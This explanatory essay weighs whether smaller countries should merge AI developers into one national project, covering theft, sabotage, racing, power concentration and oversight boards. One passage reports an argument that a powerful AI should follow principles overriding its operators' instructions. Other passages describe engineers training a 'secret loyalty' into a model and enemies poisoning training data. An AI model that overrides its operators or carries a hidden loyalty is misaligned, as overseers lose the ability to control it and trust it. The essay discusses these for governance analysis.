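A model's parameters fit on a few hard drives. A thief who copies them gets the result of an expensive training run and can train away the model's safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing parameters. A government can give that help more easily to one developer than to five.

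Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, agrees in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that one project would probably be more secure, because it would have fewer separate systems to protect and more money to protect them. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so one huge project could be as exposed as several small ones, and it would attract more determined attacks. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several developers, either by protecting them itself or by setting strict standards.

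A single site is also easy to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, criticise a proposed American project in the desert because satellites could easily see it and an enemy could strike it pre-emptively. They expect powerful states to sabotage any AI project that seems to threaten their survival, whether its owner might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

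The sabotage could begin with spying. An enemy might then secretly corrupt the training data, or bribe an employee to do it, and later attack the cooling or power supply through the internet. Missiles would be a last resort. Burying the data centre would protect it from some of this, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. An underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal employees, and sabotage during construction.

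They hope this threat will discourage reckless projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the standoff would be stable. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments see what was happening and interfere. It seems unlikely that a government would choose such a level of security, or keep to it as technology changed.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about superpowers, and their argument hardly applies to a country that is far from dominating anyone. A foreign state that bombed a Korean data centre would be taking a big risk to stop a model worse than one it could download. The champion's parameters are also less worth stealing if better ones are free. If the champion publishes its parameters, it does not need to guard them, although thieves may still want its customers' data or the industrial records that Noetra's shareholders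 plan to share.

Accidents are a more serious problem for a small country with one site. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took down more than 600 South Korean public services and destroyed a storage system for civil servants' files, which had no outside backup. A country that keeps all its AI chips in one building could lose its whole national project to a similar fire. It can copy its models' parameters to a second site cheaply, but a second set of chips would cost as much as the first.

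### Care

A country's only AI developer can pause work without losing customers or staff to a domestic rival. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms which delay a release for extra tests may lose market share to less cautious ones. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. A national project could set one rule for when to pause and expect everyone in the country to follow it.

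More time also allows more safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that researchers use today's models to work out how to make the next ones safe. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it, so developers reach any given level of capability knowing less about how to control it.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances of a serious mistake. If each of four laboratories has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of them will. Merging them would reduce the risk unless the merged laboratory was almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as each had been. In practice, laboratories use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. If their mistakes were perfectly correlated, the risk would already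 be 5% before the merger, so merging them wouldn't reduce it.

The merged laboratory could well be more dangerous than each of the originals, because nobody in the country would be well placed to check its work. Forethought points out that competing developers examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A state project is likely to publish less, especially if the military uses its models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race itself encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If the project's managers decided that a strange test result was harmless, outsiders might not have the access or skill to challenge them.

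If a champion publishes its model's parameters, foreign researchers can test the model without asking permission, although they can't see how the developer trained it or which models it uses internally before releasing them. However, the developer can't recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

A country can also have one developer and still keep some competition among the firms that build products on its models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the AI market and finds that developers generally invest more in safety when these firms compete with one another. The firms have to pay when the developer's model fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Japan's plan for a shared base model with many companies building on it fits this arrangement quite well. But the incentive covers only harms that the developer's customers have to pay for, so it does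 much less to protect the victims of a cyberattack that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Being behind can make a government less careful. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if the state waits. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

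Smaller countries have less to fear from their rivals than the superpowers in these examples do, but their politicians may still be in a hurry. Noetra's president calls the venture Japan's last chance, and South Korea's ministers have promised a frontier-level model for trillions of won. An official who has made such a promise will find it awkward to tell parliament that the finished model is too dangerous to release.

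On the other hand, a country that is behind can learn from the leaders' accidents. By the time DeepSeek reached about the level of GPT-5, people had used GPT-5 for eight months and found many of its faults. A Korean developer could copy the safeguards that worked and test for the failures others had reported. This advantage costs nothing, but it shrinks as the country catches up.

### Who commands the project

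Forethought's best guess is that merging the West's leading developers would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that the question is very uncertain. Developers with competitors have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives many people access to them, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself. A single project would also probably work more closely with the government than several separate developers would, because a president has time to deal with only a limited number of laboratories.

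Concentrated control makes it easier to misuse AI in a coup, because a coup normally needs the cooperation of many people and AI could replace some of them. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems doing the same jobs might have obeyed at once. Katzke and Futerman argue that a powerful AI should have principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

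Employees could misuse the project too. A small group of engineers could give a model what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while it seemed to serve everyone. If a ministry then used the model to write its software, the hidden instructions could spread to systems outside the original project. Outside experts are more likely to detect this when several developers employ people who know what to look for.

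Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use their own judgement to rate the risks of an American national project and of a lightly regulated private industry. They think the national project would lower the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI from high to low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases.

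Barnett and Scher consider human extinction likely on the present course, while Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI below 10%. Both are nevertheless wary of a single American project. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare for an international halt to frontier development, whereas Forethought wants to improve the design of both single and multiple projects.

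Concentrated power is less of a worry in a country behind the frontier, as long as its people can use foreign AI, because merging the country's developers would give the government control of only one supplier out of many. A Korean president with sole control of the national champion would still have a worse model than any journalist with a subscription to an American one. Citizens, companies and opposition parties could also download free Chinese models.

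That changes if the government bars foreign models from public offices, or if the US cuts off access. A model a year out of date can still read millions of messages, draft police reports or decide which citizens to audit. Its power would come from its role in the state, and a domestic monopoly would make that role easier to secure. A government that wants only domestic AI in its army and police therefore has good reason to keep at least two suppliers, even if one of them is slightly worse.

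A country that depends on a foreign supplier must also worry about who controls that supplier. In June 2026, officials in Washington showed that they could switch off two models worldwide. A domestic champion moves some of that power to a government that local voters can remove. A multinational project, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would divide the power among several governments.

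### Overseeing a single developer

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make a single US AI project safer, but doesn't say whether the country should have one. A board of technical experts would decide whether the project could start a larger training run or use a finished model in its own research. Congress would give the board its powers by law, so that managers couldn't ignore it.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the engineers to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) at four points:

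1. Before the main training run begins.
2. After it ends and before further training on particular skills.
3. Before staff use the model in their own work.
4. Before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power.

Each approval would require more than a simple majority of the board. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects this rule to cause pauses. Pauses are a serious drawback for a country trying to catch up, and its government would be tempted to weaken the rule. Such a country's models should at least be easier to approve, since more capable ones are already in use elsewhere.

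Junior staff could also briefly stop a training run if they saw something alarming, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. They would have to explain why within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. The project would protect whistleblowers and give employees a formal way to dispute safety decisions.

The design divides authority among groups. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, and elected leaders would decide how to use it. An audit team would check that the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Another group, with no part in building the models, would track foreign progress, because the builders might exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German progress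 had made them less careful.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal, but the suggestion to copy the American board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities does help with it. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate must approve them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The same procedure would be a weaker check in Britain or Canada, where the prime minister's party usually controls the lower house of parliament. Such countries could let the opposition choose some members or require a two-thirds vote for approval.

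Forethought suggests limiting what the project may do. The project could train the base model and test its safety, but would have to share a version close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt it and sell access. Many people would then have AI almost as good as the government's. Forethought admits that a powerful project might ignore such rules, whereas a developer with competitors has to share its models to survive.

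Smaller countries would struggle to find independent evaluators. Many experts on large models in South Korea or Canada already work for the developers that the government would merge. Hastings-Woodhouse could recommend several American organisations with the right expertise, but a smaller country may have to look abroad. The American and British institutes that jointly tested Kimi K3 could examine an ally's model before release. The ally would have to trust them with the model's parameters, and some politicians would object because the project is meant to reduce dependence on foreigners.

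A government has the most influence before it hands over the money. South Korea could make outside testing and whistleblower protection conditions of receiving the 10,000 chips in its frontier project. Japan could ask Noetra's yearly reviewers to assess safety as well as progress. Such conditions would be much harder to add once the developer has the chips and the country has no alternative.

All these checks can work without a merger. Forethought proposes a central body whose approval any developer would need before it trained a much more capable model. The White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 is far weaker. It covers safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models. A country with three or four developers could pass a stricter law that let the government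 stop all of them at once. No developer could then profit from a domestic rival's pause, and preventing that was one of the best safety arguments for a merger.
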